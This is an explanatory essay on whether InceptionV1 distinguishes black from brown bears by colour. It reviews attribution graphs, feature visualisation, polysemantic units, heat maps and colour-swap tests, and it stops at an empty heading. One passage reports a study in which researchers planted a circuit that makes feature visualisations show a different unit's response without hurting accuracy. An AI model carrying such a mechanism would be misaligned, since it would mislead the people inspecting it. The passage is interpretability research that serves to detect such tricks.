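# Checking whether an image classifier uses the cues people use: colour in telling similar animals apart

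## What it means for a classifier to decide as a person does

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) looked inside a widely used classifier called InceptionV1 and reported that it appears to tell black bears from brown bears by colour, which "may be the primary feature humans may classify by". They offered this as a small piece of evidence on the larger question of whether neural networks decide on the same grounds as people. The claim concerns photographs, a program, people and, by implication, the bears themselves, so no single kind of evidence could support all of it.

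### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph reaches the program as a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. InceptionV1 is a convolutional neural network, which turns this grid into a score for every category through a series of layers. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) sets out the steps for beginners. In a convolutional layer, a small block of numbers called the kernel slides across the image. At each position, the program multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixel values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. The output is a new grid, with large values wherever the image resembles the kernel's pattern. A channel is one such learned filter together with its output grid.

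Later layers repeat the operation on the channels of the layer before. Leaving out the constant, Hohman and colleagues write it as

$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K_i^{(j)}$$

where $X_i$ is channel $i$ of the earlier layer, $K_i^{(j)}$ is the slice of kernel $j$ that applies to it, the star stands for the sliding multiplication, and $Y_j$ is the new channel. In the first layer $i$ runs over red, green and blue only, so colour is available from the start. A kernel with positive weights on red and equal negative weights on blue responds to reddish-brown fur and hardly at all to black or grey fur, where the values nearly cancel. Between convolutions, the network sets negative values to zero and shrinks the maps. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and simple textures, those in later layers to parts such as ears and faces.

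The last layer produces one raw number, a logit, for each category. A function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into class scores that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The ratio of the black-bear score to the brown-bear score therefore depends only on the difference between the two logits. A difference of 1 makes one score about 2.7 times the other. A channel that responds to any bear's face and raises both logits equally doesn't change the ratio, so it doesn't help distinguish a black bear from a brown bear.

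### What training rewards

Nobody sets the kernels by hand. Wei, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, state the aim of training as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{L}(y, f(x;\theta))\right]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its label, $f(x;\theta)$ the network's output given its adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that grows as the output departs from the label. Training changes $\theta$ to reduce the average loss. A cue is any property of an image that can help decide its category. The expression has no terms for particular cues such as fur, outline or habitat, so training reinforces the use of whichever cues lower the loss.

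Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the consequence with a toy problem. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. The network had learned to use location, whereas a person would have used shape. (A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because of its design.) Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on test images from the same source as the training images, so accuracy on those images doesn't show which rule a network uses.

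InceptionV1 was trained on photographs from ImageNet, a collection that by August 2014 held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Researchers mostly use a benchmark drawn from it, with 1,000 categories and, since 2012, 1,281,167 training photographs. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), ImageNet's makers searched the web for each category's names in several languages, then paid members of the public to vote on whether each result showed the category, giving them a definition and a Wikipedia link. On this benchmark, InceptionV1 places the right category among its five highest scores 89.5% of the time.

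In 2012 the ImageNet challenge organisers replaced 90 of the categories with dog breeds to test fine-grained recognition, which means telling apart categories that look much alike. A Siberian husky and an Alaskan malamute differ little, while two photographs of the same breed can vary a great deal in pose and scale. Wei and colleagues identify this combination of small differences between categories and large differences within them as the central difficulty. Black and brown bears share most of the features that make a bear recognisable, and a large area of differently coloured fur is an easy difference for a classifier to learn.

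Labels are also less reliable when categories are hard to tell apart. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 specialists to check the 13,450 validation images in the benchmark's 269 wild-animal categories, and the specialists judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. Of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret", 48 showed something else, nearly always a pet ferret photographed indoors. Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 test images themselves and found 5 errors. Wild animals make up about 27% of the benchmark, so at the specialists' error rate that sample should have contained about fifty mislabelled animals. It probably did, and most went unnoticed because only a specialist would recognise the mistakes.

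This matters for any comparison with people because training on such labels rewards a network for reproducing what photographers and paid voters thought a species looked like. If they sorted bears by colour, that alone would make colour separate the two categories in the dataset, and a network trained on it would learn to sort by colour too.

### Four questions in one claim

The bear claim runs together four questions, and a yes to one does not bring a yes to the others.

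- Does colour separate the two categories in this set of images? If it does, it is a diagnostic cue. Comparing the photographs is enough to find out, with no network involved.
- Does the model depend on colour? This is a question about reliance: how far a decision-maker's answers depend on a cue, measured by removing or changing the cue and recording what happens.
- Do people depend on it? The same definition applies, but the evidence has to come from experiments on people.
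- Does colour separate the real species outside this set of images? Only then is it a valid cue, and here the authority is field biology.

Reliance on a cue is a matter of degree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measure it by relative accuracy, which is accuracy with the cue suppressed divided by accuracy on the unaltered images. When they cut photographs into small patches and shuffled the patches, which breaks up local shape, ResNet50, a standard network, kept 28% of its accuracy and people kept 76%. Both relied on local shape, but the network relied on it much more, so it would be odd to say they decide alike.

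Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, add that the drop in performance when a cue is altered depends on both how much the model relied on the cue and how much information about the category the alteration destroyed. They also note that a network can encode a cue in its middle layers without that cue determining the output. A channel that responds to black fur is therefore evidence that the network encodes fur colour, but it doesn't show that the network relies on fur colour to classify the animal.

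Suppose two species of finch share a valley. Both have red breasts in summer and grey ones in winter, but one always has a thicker bill. A photographer takes pictures of the thick-billed species in summer and the thin-billed species in winter, and someone trains a network on them. Breast colour is diagnostic in these pictures, and suppose the network relies on it. Breast colour is not valid, however, so next winter the network will label every finch thin-billed. The local birdwatchers go by the bill, which is both diagnostic and valid, but which the network does not use. Now suppose visitors who have never noticed a finch's bill see the same pictures and go by breast colour. They will agree with the network completely, and in winter both will mislabel the thick-billed finches.

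ImageNet contains a real counterpart to the finches. Luccioni and Rolnick found people in 61.6% of the images across five of its fish categories, including the tench, a freshwater fish. The people were typically anglers holding up a catch, so hands help to identify a tench in ImageNet, though not in a river. Hohman and colleagues traced the channels most active for tench and found detectors for fingers, hands and people from the early layers on, but none for fish or scales until a middle layer.

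### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Evidence about what goes on inside a network usually comes as an explanation, such as a synthetic picture of what activates a channel or a heat map of the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language software, distinguishes two qualities of such explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find it or, as researchers often score it, how well it matches the reasons people give.

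An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a second program, trained on reasons written by people, that writes out reasons for a model's decisions. Its output will sound sensible whatever the model did. They imagine a judge who takes such an explanation at face value when a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

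They give two reasons against using human opinion to test whether an explanation is faithful. People cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Reasons collected from people cannot serve as an answer key either, because they reflect what the model ought to have done, and an explanation has to account for the model's wrong decisions as well as its right ones. So when a viewer looks at a picture of black fur drawn from the network and recognises the cue they would have used, the match is direct evidence only of plausibility. Finding out whether black fur affects the network's output requires changing the colour or the channel.

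Researchers in explainable AI routinely score explanations by how well they agree with people, a criterion called plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), which criticises the practice, cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their method quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

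Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong in some cases, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether it is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. For example, "it goes by colour" might describe InceptionV1 fairly well on close-up photographs of bears but poorly on photographs of distant bears in snow.

### Why anyone wants the check

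The most practical reason to compare a classifier's cues with a person's is debugging. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. Their explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them labelled atheism. The accuracy figure didn't reveal this fault, but a reader who knows that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion can see it at once in the explanations.

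The same kind of comparison revealed a fault in a classifier of husky and malamute photographs. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) identified grass and the tops of human heads among the features that influenced its choices. Pasting a person into the corner of sixty photographs cut the average husky score from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the malamute score, whereas a blank patch cut it only to 0.342. In both cases, the useful evidence was a mismatch with human reasons. A match is much less useful for debugging, because the person checking the classifier may share its fault.

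People also want reasons to trust a classifier. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that to trust a model to be correct, a user needs to know its accuracy and also the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They argue that a user can have some trust even in a model that is right half the time, if an explanation shows which cases it tends to get right. They call trust intrinsic when it rests on the model's observable reasoning and extrinsic when it rests on the model's behaviour. If the bear finding is taken as a reason to trust the classifier, that trust is intrinsic.

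The hope of predicting failures is closely tied to trust. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that if a model is accurate where people are accurate and errs where they err, we can expect to lose nothing by handing control to it, but if it errs on inputs that people get right, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person in charge. A shared cue seems like a reason to expect shared errors. Whether shared errors are welcome depends on the task, and here they offer little reassurance, because wildlife agencies tell people not to trust colour when identifying bears. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that we do not always want a model to agree with the human rule, and that in medicine or safety-critical work its purpose may be to do better than people.

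## How the bear comparison was made and what it shows

Hohman and colleagues found the bear result with Summit, an interactive program that condenses a network's responses to all the photographs of one class into a single diagram. Most earlier tools explained one photograph or one channel at a time, which makes it hard to find a common pattern across hundreds of explanations. Summit's diagram, called an attribution graph, shows the channels that respond most strongly to a class and the earlier channels that feed them. It covers InceptionV1's nine main layers, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output.

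### Building an attribution graph

Summit runs every photograph through the network and notes each channel's largest response anywhere in the image. For photograph $i$ and channel $j$ of layer $l$, with $h$ and $w$ marking the position in the image, this is

$$Z^l_{ij} = \max_{h,w}\, Y^l_{hwj}(x_i)$$

The maximum registers that a pattern is strongly present somewhere and ignores how much of the picture it fills. Hohman and colleagues preferred it to the mean, which they thought might dampen relevant channels. Summit then divides each photograph's values by their total, so that they become shares of the layer's response:

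$$\hat{Z}^l_{ij} = \frac{Z^l_{ij}}{\sum_k Z^l_{ik}}$$

Summit records channels in order of their share, largest first, until their combined share passes 3%. In a layer of 500 equally active channels this would take about 15 of them, but usually a few channels are much more active than the rest, so the list is shorter. The importance of channel $j$ for class $c$, written $A^l_{cj}$, is the number of photographs in the class for which Summit recorded that channel.

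Counting shows which channels are busy but not how they connect. For the connections, Summit goes back to the convolution formula, in which a channel is the sum of one term for each channel in the layer before. Each term is a grid of its own, and Summit again takes the maximum:

$$L_{ij} = \max_{h,w}\,\left(X_i * K_i^{(j)}\right)_{hw}$$

For each photograph and each later channel, Summit records the five earlier channels with the largest values. It then counts the photographs in the class in which earlier channel $i$ was among the five strongest contributors to later channel $j$. This count is $I^l_{cij}$.

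The channels and connections now form a network diagram with a few thousand points and a few hundred thousand lines, far too many to read. To thin it out, Summit uses personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed for ranking web pages. It repeatedly updates a score $r_j$ for every channel, and the usual way to write the update is

$$r_j \leftarrow (1-d)\,v_j + d\sum_i r_i\,\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}$$

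The weight $w_{ij}$ is the connection count from $I$, $v_j$ is the channel's count from $A$ divided by the largest count in its layer, and $d$ is a fixed fraction. A channel scores high if it often responds strongly or if high-scoring channels feed it. After 100 rounds, Summit keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer, up to 7.5% of that layer's total score.

The program shows each surviving channel as its feature visualisation, a synthetic image optimised to make that channel respond strongly. Channels recorded more often get larger pictures, and stronger connections get thicker lines. Hovering over a channel shows the ten patches from real photographs that activate it most. Names such as "black fur" come from a person looking at the pictures, not from the program.

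### Four bears and three channels

Suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to dark fur, muzzles and grass, and the class has four photographs of black bears. A 3% threshold would be useless with so few channels, so this example uses 55%. Each row of responses adds up to 10, so the shares are easy to read.

| Photograph | Dark fur | Muzzle | Grass | Channels recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
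| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | dark fur |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | dark fur, muzzle |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 | muzzle |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | grass, dark fur |

The counts are 3 for dark fur, 2 for muzzle and 1 for grass. Suppose also that the next layer has a channel for bear heads, and that we keep only its strongest contributor in each photograph. If that is the muzzle channel in photographs 1 to 3 and the dark-fur channel in photograph 4, the muzzle connection has a weight of 3 and the dark-fur connection has a weight of 1. Grass has the lowest count and no connection, so we leave it out of the graph. The graph shows a large picture of dark fur and a smaller one of a muzzle, both joined to a bear head, with the thicker line coming from the muzzle.

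Repeating the exercise with four brown bears will probably turn up the muzzle and head channels again, but a brown-fur channel, if the layer has one, will replace the dark-fur channel. The graphs will therefore differ in fur colour.

### What the graphs showed

Hohman and colleagues compared the two classes by intersecting the real graphs for black bear and brown bear. In mixed4c, a middle layer, the classes share many channels. Nearer the output the paths diverge, and by the end separate channels represent black fur, brown fur and the bears' faces, while others represent general "bear-ness".

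The paper's conclusion about colour is tentative, and the human side of the comparison is only what a person "would likely say". The paper describes this as only one example, notes that the distinguishing features probably won't always be the ones we expect, and suggests attribution graphs as a way to test hypotheses about them. The figure caption is a little firmer: the discrimination "aligns with how humans might classify bears".

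They handled the tench differently. The early finger and hand channels surprised them, as did the fish channels that finally appeared in mixed4d, because these covered only the body, with no eye, face or fin. So they looked at the photographs, most of which showed someone holding the fish. They then chose a fish that people don't hold, the lionfish, which has venomous spines. If the hand channels came from people holding the tench, the lionfish graph should have none. It had none, and consisted largely of channels for stripes and quills, with one for orange fish near the end.

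The paper supports its tench result with an explanation of where the channels came from, a look at the data and a prediction that could have failed, but it supports its bear result only with the graphs. This imbalance arises easily because people are more likely to check results they didn't expect. A comparable check for the bears would have been to find two similar animals of the same colour and see whether their graphs still diverged into differently coloured fur. The paper's statement that the tench prediction is "dependent on" a hands-holding-fish feature also goes beyond the evidence, because nobody removed the hands from the photographs to see whether the score fell.

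### From a busy channel to a choice

Summit's graph stops at mixed5b, one step short of the class scores. In that last step InceptionV1 averages each channel over the image and multiplies the average by a separate weight for each class. Leaving out the constants, the difference between the logits, which decides between the bears, is

$$z_{\text{black}} - z_{\text{brown}} = \sum_j \left(w_{\text{black},j} - w_{\text{brown},j}\right)\bar{a}_j$$

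where $\bar{a}_j$ is the average response of channel $j$. A channel affects the choice only to the extent that its two weights differ, and neither weight enters into Summit's counts.

Suppose the toy channels fed the class scores directly. In one photograph, dark fur averages 2, with weights of 0.50 for black bear and 0.45 for brown bear, so it adds 0.1 to the difference between the two scores. The muzzle channel averages only 0.5, but its weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so it adds 0.4. The muzzle contributes four times as much to the choice, although dark fur has the higher count and the larger picture. These numbers are invented, and fur may well contribute more in the real network. The real numbers are easy to read out of the network, but the bear comparison doesn't report them.

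Summit also groups photographs by their labels, regardless of how the network classified them. Black-bear photographs contain black fur, so a network's black-fur channel will tend to appear in the black-bear graph even if the network uses that channel only to recognise Labradors. ImageNet has many photographs of dark-coated dogs, so training could produce such a channel even without bears. The graphs are therefore good evidence that colour differs between the two sets of photographs and that InceptionV1 encodes the difference close to its output. They make it reasonable to guess that the network relies on colour, but Hohman and colleagues didn't test this by recolouring the bears or switching off the fur channels.

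A correction by Hohman and colleagues shows how badly frequency can mislead. They found five channels that responded strongly whatever the photograph showed, including channel 67 of mixed3a, which responds to the frame of the image. These channels had been "incorrectly indicating important features in many classes", so the researchers excluded all five and recomputed every graph. They could spot the fault because an image frame is obviously irrelevant to what the photograph shows. A channel with equally little effect on the classifier's choice but a sensible-looking picture would have stayed in the graph.

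The choice of example also matters, because the paper shows only one of the 499,500 possible pairs from a thousand classes, and its authors don't report how many others they looked at. For the human half of the comparison, they guessed what a person would say and ran no experiment on people.

### Naming a channel from a picture

The words "black fur" rest mainly on feature visualisation. The method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase a channel's average response:

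$$x^* = \arg\max_x\left[\bar{a}_j(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

$R$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without a constraint like this, the result tends to look like noise. The constraint also affects how the image looks, so the image is partly a product of the method.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much people learn about InceptionV1's channels from these synthetic pictures. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly excited a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images (guessing gives 50%). With real photographs instead, they were right 92% of the time and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay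 people. The task was deliberately easy, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range. In Summit, the ten real patches shown on hovering are therefore probably a better guide to a channel than the synthetic picture that represents it in the graph.

The patches still reveal little about whether a channel uses colour. A patch of a black bear's coat is black, shaggy and part of a bear, so ten such patches don't show which of these properties the channel depends on. The face channels have the same problem, because a channel that responds more strongly to brown bears' faces could be responding to their colour, their shape or both.

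Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a task closer to this question. They took a photograph that strongly excited an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different spot. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more. Online participants were right 67% of the time when they saw synthetic images of what the channel supposedly responds to, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. The experimenters filled each patch with the average colour of the pixels it covered, so a square over black fur would have been black. The test therefore bears more on shape and texture than on colour.

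Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, reran a task like Borowski's on two other networks, but replaced the strongly exciting reference images with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what it detects. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, because the weakly exciting images let them work out what the unit did not detect. Part of a good score on such a task can therefore come from elimination, which makes the older success rates look less impressive.

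Colin and colleagues then asked people to click where a feature would appear in a new photograph, or to describe it in their own words and rate their confidence. Of six newer networks, DINOv2 had the features people felt most confident about, but it came last both on the clicking task and on how much people's descriptions agreed. People also confidently gave some features the wrong names. So even if everyone who looks at a channel says "black fur" without hesitation, that is weak evidence that the name is right.

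Better pictures may help. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a form of feature visualisation that 58 study participants found easier to match to words and to strongly exciting photographs. But a clear picture can still misrepresent how the network handles photographs, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes*. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualisation in progress. It is right 99.49% of the time, since visualisations start from noise and never look much like photographs. The circuit passes on the original unit's response when the input is a photograph, but a different unit's response when it is a visualisation. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs, for example, then yields a picture of a doughnut. Scrambling the pictures for the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy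 only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Nobody suspects that Summit's copy of InceptionV1 contains such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the ordinary network. They made a visualisation for each output class, fed it back in and compared each layer's responses with its responses to real photographs. A score of 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 for the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The test used visualisations of whole classes, whose correct content is known, so it doesn't directly test a visualisation of a fur channel.

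There is also a mathematical limit. Let $f$ be a unit's response to any image, and let $D$ be any rule for predicting responses from the unit's most and least exciting images and its responses to those two. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for every neural-network unit there is another, $f'$, with the same extreme images and values, for which

$$\max_x\left|f'(x) - D(x)\right| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

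Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest response does as well as that, so the picture guarantees no improvement on a blind guess. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Borowski's participants clearly did learn something from the pictures. Still, the image that excites a channel most doesn't show what else the channel responds to. That image may be pure black fur while the channel also responds at 70% strength to shadows, tyres or wet rock. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always alongside other methods. The bear comparison does pair its pictures with real patches, and it works well as exploration.

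### Whether a channel has one meaning

Calling a channel "black fur" also implies that it detects only one feature. The standard counterexample, described by Anthropic (2023), is a single unit in InceptionV1 itself that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network with more features to represent than units stores unrelated features in overlapping combinations of units. If that is right, a channel's name can be accurate for one class and wrong for another, and the same feature may be spread over several channels.

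One way to deal with this is to separate the features mixed within each unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's responses as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. According to *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), earlier work had used this method to find interpretable features within polysemantic units in mixed5b, the last layer of the bear graphs. *DUNE* (2026) instead groups a channel's strong responses by which earlier channels caused them, then replaces the channel with one subunit per group. The subunits' responses add up exactly to the original, so the network computes what it did before. Splitting a "black fur" channel this way could show whether part of it detects something else, such as tyres.

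Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, who worked on the early studies of InceptionV1 and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames the difficulty of interpreting its late layers on flaws in the architecture and on weak tools. Early researchers found almost no interpretable units in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units there were easy to interpret. According to a summary of the argument, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the unit that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share.

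This is encouraging for anyone repeating the bear comparison on a newer network, but less so for the original result, because Summit used the original InceptionV1 and the bears' paths separate towards the very end of that network, where its units were hardest to interpret. Cammarata finds, though, that even the messiest units in retrained copies of the old design mix related concepts, not random ones. A fur channel, for example, might also respond to other dark animals.

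The essay's larger claim is about language models. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses as separate poles. He acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

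Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made firmer measurements on another language model in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that most neurons have either a single function or one that far outweighs the others, though some are polysemantic. They could also switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses at each step and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. If image classifiers behave similarly, looking only at the strongest responses, as Summit does, loses less than one might fear. But the 92.2% figure does not hold for every model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in error and found that those in the Gemma 3 family had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons, compared with about 8% in the companion paper's test.

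Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence for vision in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They found that units that behave alike in separately trained networks become more selective as networks grow. But the number of these shared units rises only as the total number of units to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.6, a network with ten times the units has about four times as many shared ones, so their share falls by more than half. The remaining units stay less selective. Each channel therefore has to be checked individually to see whether it has one meaning, and one useful check on a "black fur" channel would be whether other networks have it too.

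Even if a channel fires for only one thing, that may not show how it affects the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, judged language-model neurons by what they add to the output as well as by what makes them fire. One neuron promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Summit's users name channels only by what makes them fire. A channel that fires only for black fur could be adding to the score for black bears, for dark mammals in general or for a breed of dog, and its picture would look the same in each case.

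## Explanations that can register colour

When a heat map highlights a bird's breast as important to a decision, it leaves open whether the network used the breast's colour, its streaks or its outline. The arithmetic makes this unavoidable. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, takes the channels $A^k$ of a late layer and adds them up:

$$M_{hw} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{hw}\right)$$

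The weight $\alpha_k$ is how much the class score rises, on average, when channel $k$ responds more strongly. A channel for red plumage and a channel for streaked plumage may both respond at the same spot. The map adds their contributions into a single number for that spot, so it does not show how much each channel contributed. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that maps of this kind are poorly suited to showing dependence on colour.

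A Grad-CAM map that covers a whole animal does not show whether the network used the animal's shape, texture or colour. Sun (2026), in *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning*, trained a standard network to recognise more than 10,000 bird species, with 87.6% accuracy on validation images, and used the numbers it had learned for each species as measurements of the bird's appearance. Grad-CAM maps covered the whole bird and excluded the background. Sun first takes this to show that the measurements represent shape, plumage and colour, and later uses the same maps as evidence that the network relies on body plan, contrary to earlier findings that such networks rely on texture. But a network that relied entirely on feather texture would also produce whole-bird maps, because feathers cover the whole bird. The maps support a narrower conclusion, that the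 evidence comes mostly from the bird rather than the background.

Sun's second argument is that texture can't explain why the network places penguins near auks and petrels, because penguins have dense, scale-like feathers and the others don't. This is a better argument against texture, but it doesn't show that shape is the explanation. Penguins and many auks are dark above and white below, so a network that relied on colour might also place them together.

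People can misread heat maps even when they only need to tell which part of an image matters to a network. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, using networks trained on photographs with captions printed on them. They removed the captions to find out whether each network depended on the picture or the words. They then showed 50 people heat maps made by two other methods and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They answered correctly 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The colour and texture of a bear's coat would be harder to tell apart on a heat map, because they occupy the same part of the image, unlike the picture and the caption.

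### A mask for each colour channel

Wagner and colleagues designed FGVis, a method whose explanations can show colour. It looks for the smallest part of a photograph that is enough for the network to give the same answer. The photograph $x$ and the mask $m$ each have three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and the mask values lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the photograph by the mask gives the explanation, $e = m \cdot x$, which is an image that can go back into the network. The pixel values are scaled so that zero is the average colour of the training data, roughly grey, so a mask value of 1 keeps a colour channel as it was and a value of 0 replaces it with the average.

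The method finds the mask by solving

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\left[\varphi(y_x, y_e) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1\right]$$

Here $y_x$ and $y_e$ are the class's scores on the original and the masked photograph, and $\varphi$ is small when the masked photograph still gets a high score. The second term is $\lambda$ times the sum of all the mask values, so it grows as the mask keeps more of the photograph. Without it, the easiest solution would be to keep the whole photograph. The search starts with a mask of nearly all ones and takes 500 small steps, lowering the values that aren't needed to keep the score high. It tries up to 13 settings of $\lambda$ and stops when the class still has the highest score.

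Suppose a yellow pixel has the scaled values (1.2, 0.8, −1.5) for red, green and blue. A mask with one value per pixel could only fade it, for instance to a paler yellow (0.6, 0.4, −0.75). With three values per pixel, the mask (0, 0, 1) keeps only the shortage of blue. The result still looks yellowish and incurs a third of the penalty for keeping the whole pixel. If the network needs the pixel only as part of an edge, any channel with enough contrast will do, and the original colour may disappear from the explanation. A colour that remains despite the penalty is therefore a sign that the network may need it.

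Searches of this kind have a known weakness. They can produce adversarial patterns, which raise a class's score although the image contains nothing that resembles the class. FGVis guards against this by comparing each neuron's activation on the masked photograph, $h_i(e)$, with its activation on the original, $h_i(x)$. Where the original activation is zero or positive, the rule is

$$0 \le h_i(e) \le h_i(x)$$

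and the rule for negative activations is its mirror image. A feature can thus appear in the explanation only if the network found it at the same place in the original. FGVis doesn't alter the network to enforce this. The search works out how to change the mask by passing a gradient backwards through the network, and FGVis deletes the part of that gradient that runs through any neuron outside its limits.

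Wagner and colleagues tested the filter on 1,000 photographs by searching each for an explanation of the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Such an explanation should be impossible to produce. Without the filter, the search succeeded every time on all four networks tested. It turned one photograph of a lizard into an image that the network classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. With the filter, the search succeeded 0.2% of the time on one network, VGG16, and never on the other three.

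They also checked whether FGVis picks out pixels that matter, by deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring how fast the class score fell. The average score during deletion was 0.064 on ResNet50, compared with 0.108 for the best of four other methods (lower is better). But they averaged the mask over the three colour channels for this test, so it confirms only the locations of the important pixels, not their colours.

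### School buses and red dogs

Wagner and colleagues compared explanations for two kinds of vehicle in VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet. Yellow dominated the explanations for school buses, whereas those for minivans consisted mostly of edges and showed little of the paint colour. They treated this as a first indication and tested it by swapping the colour channels of the original photographs. They used two rearrangements that move every channel, one turning yellow into magenta and the other turning it into cyan, without changing the outlines. They then counted how many of the photographs the network had originally classified correctly kept their label.

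| Class | Correct before the swap | Kept their label, average of both swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a reddish hound) | 31 | 0% |
| Rhodesian ridgeback | 35 | 0% |
| Goldfinch | 48 | 3.1% |
| School bus | 42 | 8.3% |
| Minivan | 21 | 83.3% |
| Weimaraner (a grey dog) | 44 | 96.6% |
| Zebra | 47 | 100% |

Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 80 lost at least 75% of their correct answers. The numbers per class are small, and the choice of swap can matter. Of the 21 minivans, 15 were still classified correctly after one swap and 20 after the other. But the gap between minivans and school buses is far too large to be explained by small numbers or the choice of swap, and it agrees with the mask results.

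The dog results are more relevant to the bear question than the bus results. A redbone with a purple or green coat still has a hound's ears and muzzle, but VGG16 misidentified every one. It could name the breed only when the colours were roughly right. Recolouring also made the photographs very strange, which could account for some of the errors.

Grey, black and white have equal amounts of red, green and blue, so swapping the channels leaves a zebra black and white and a Weimaraner nearly grey. Their high scores at the bottom of the table are therefore weak evidence about whether the network relies on their colour. The same problem would spoil a test on bears, because brown bears would turn purple or green while black bears stayed black. Neither bear is among the 19 most affected or 19 least affected classes that Wagner and colleagues list.

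### Prototypes with a reason attached

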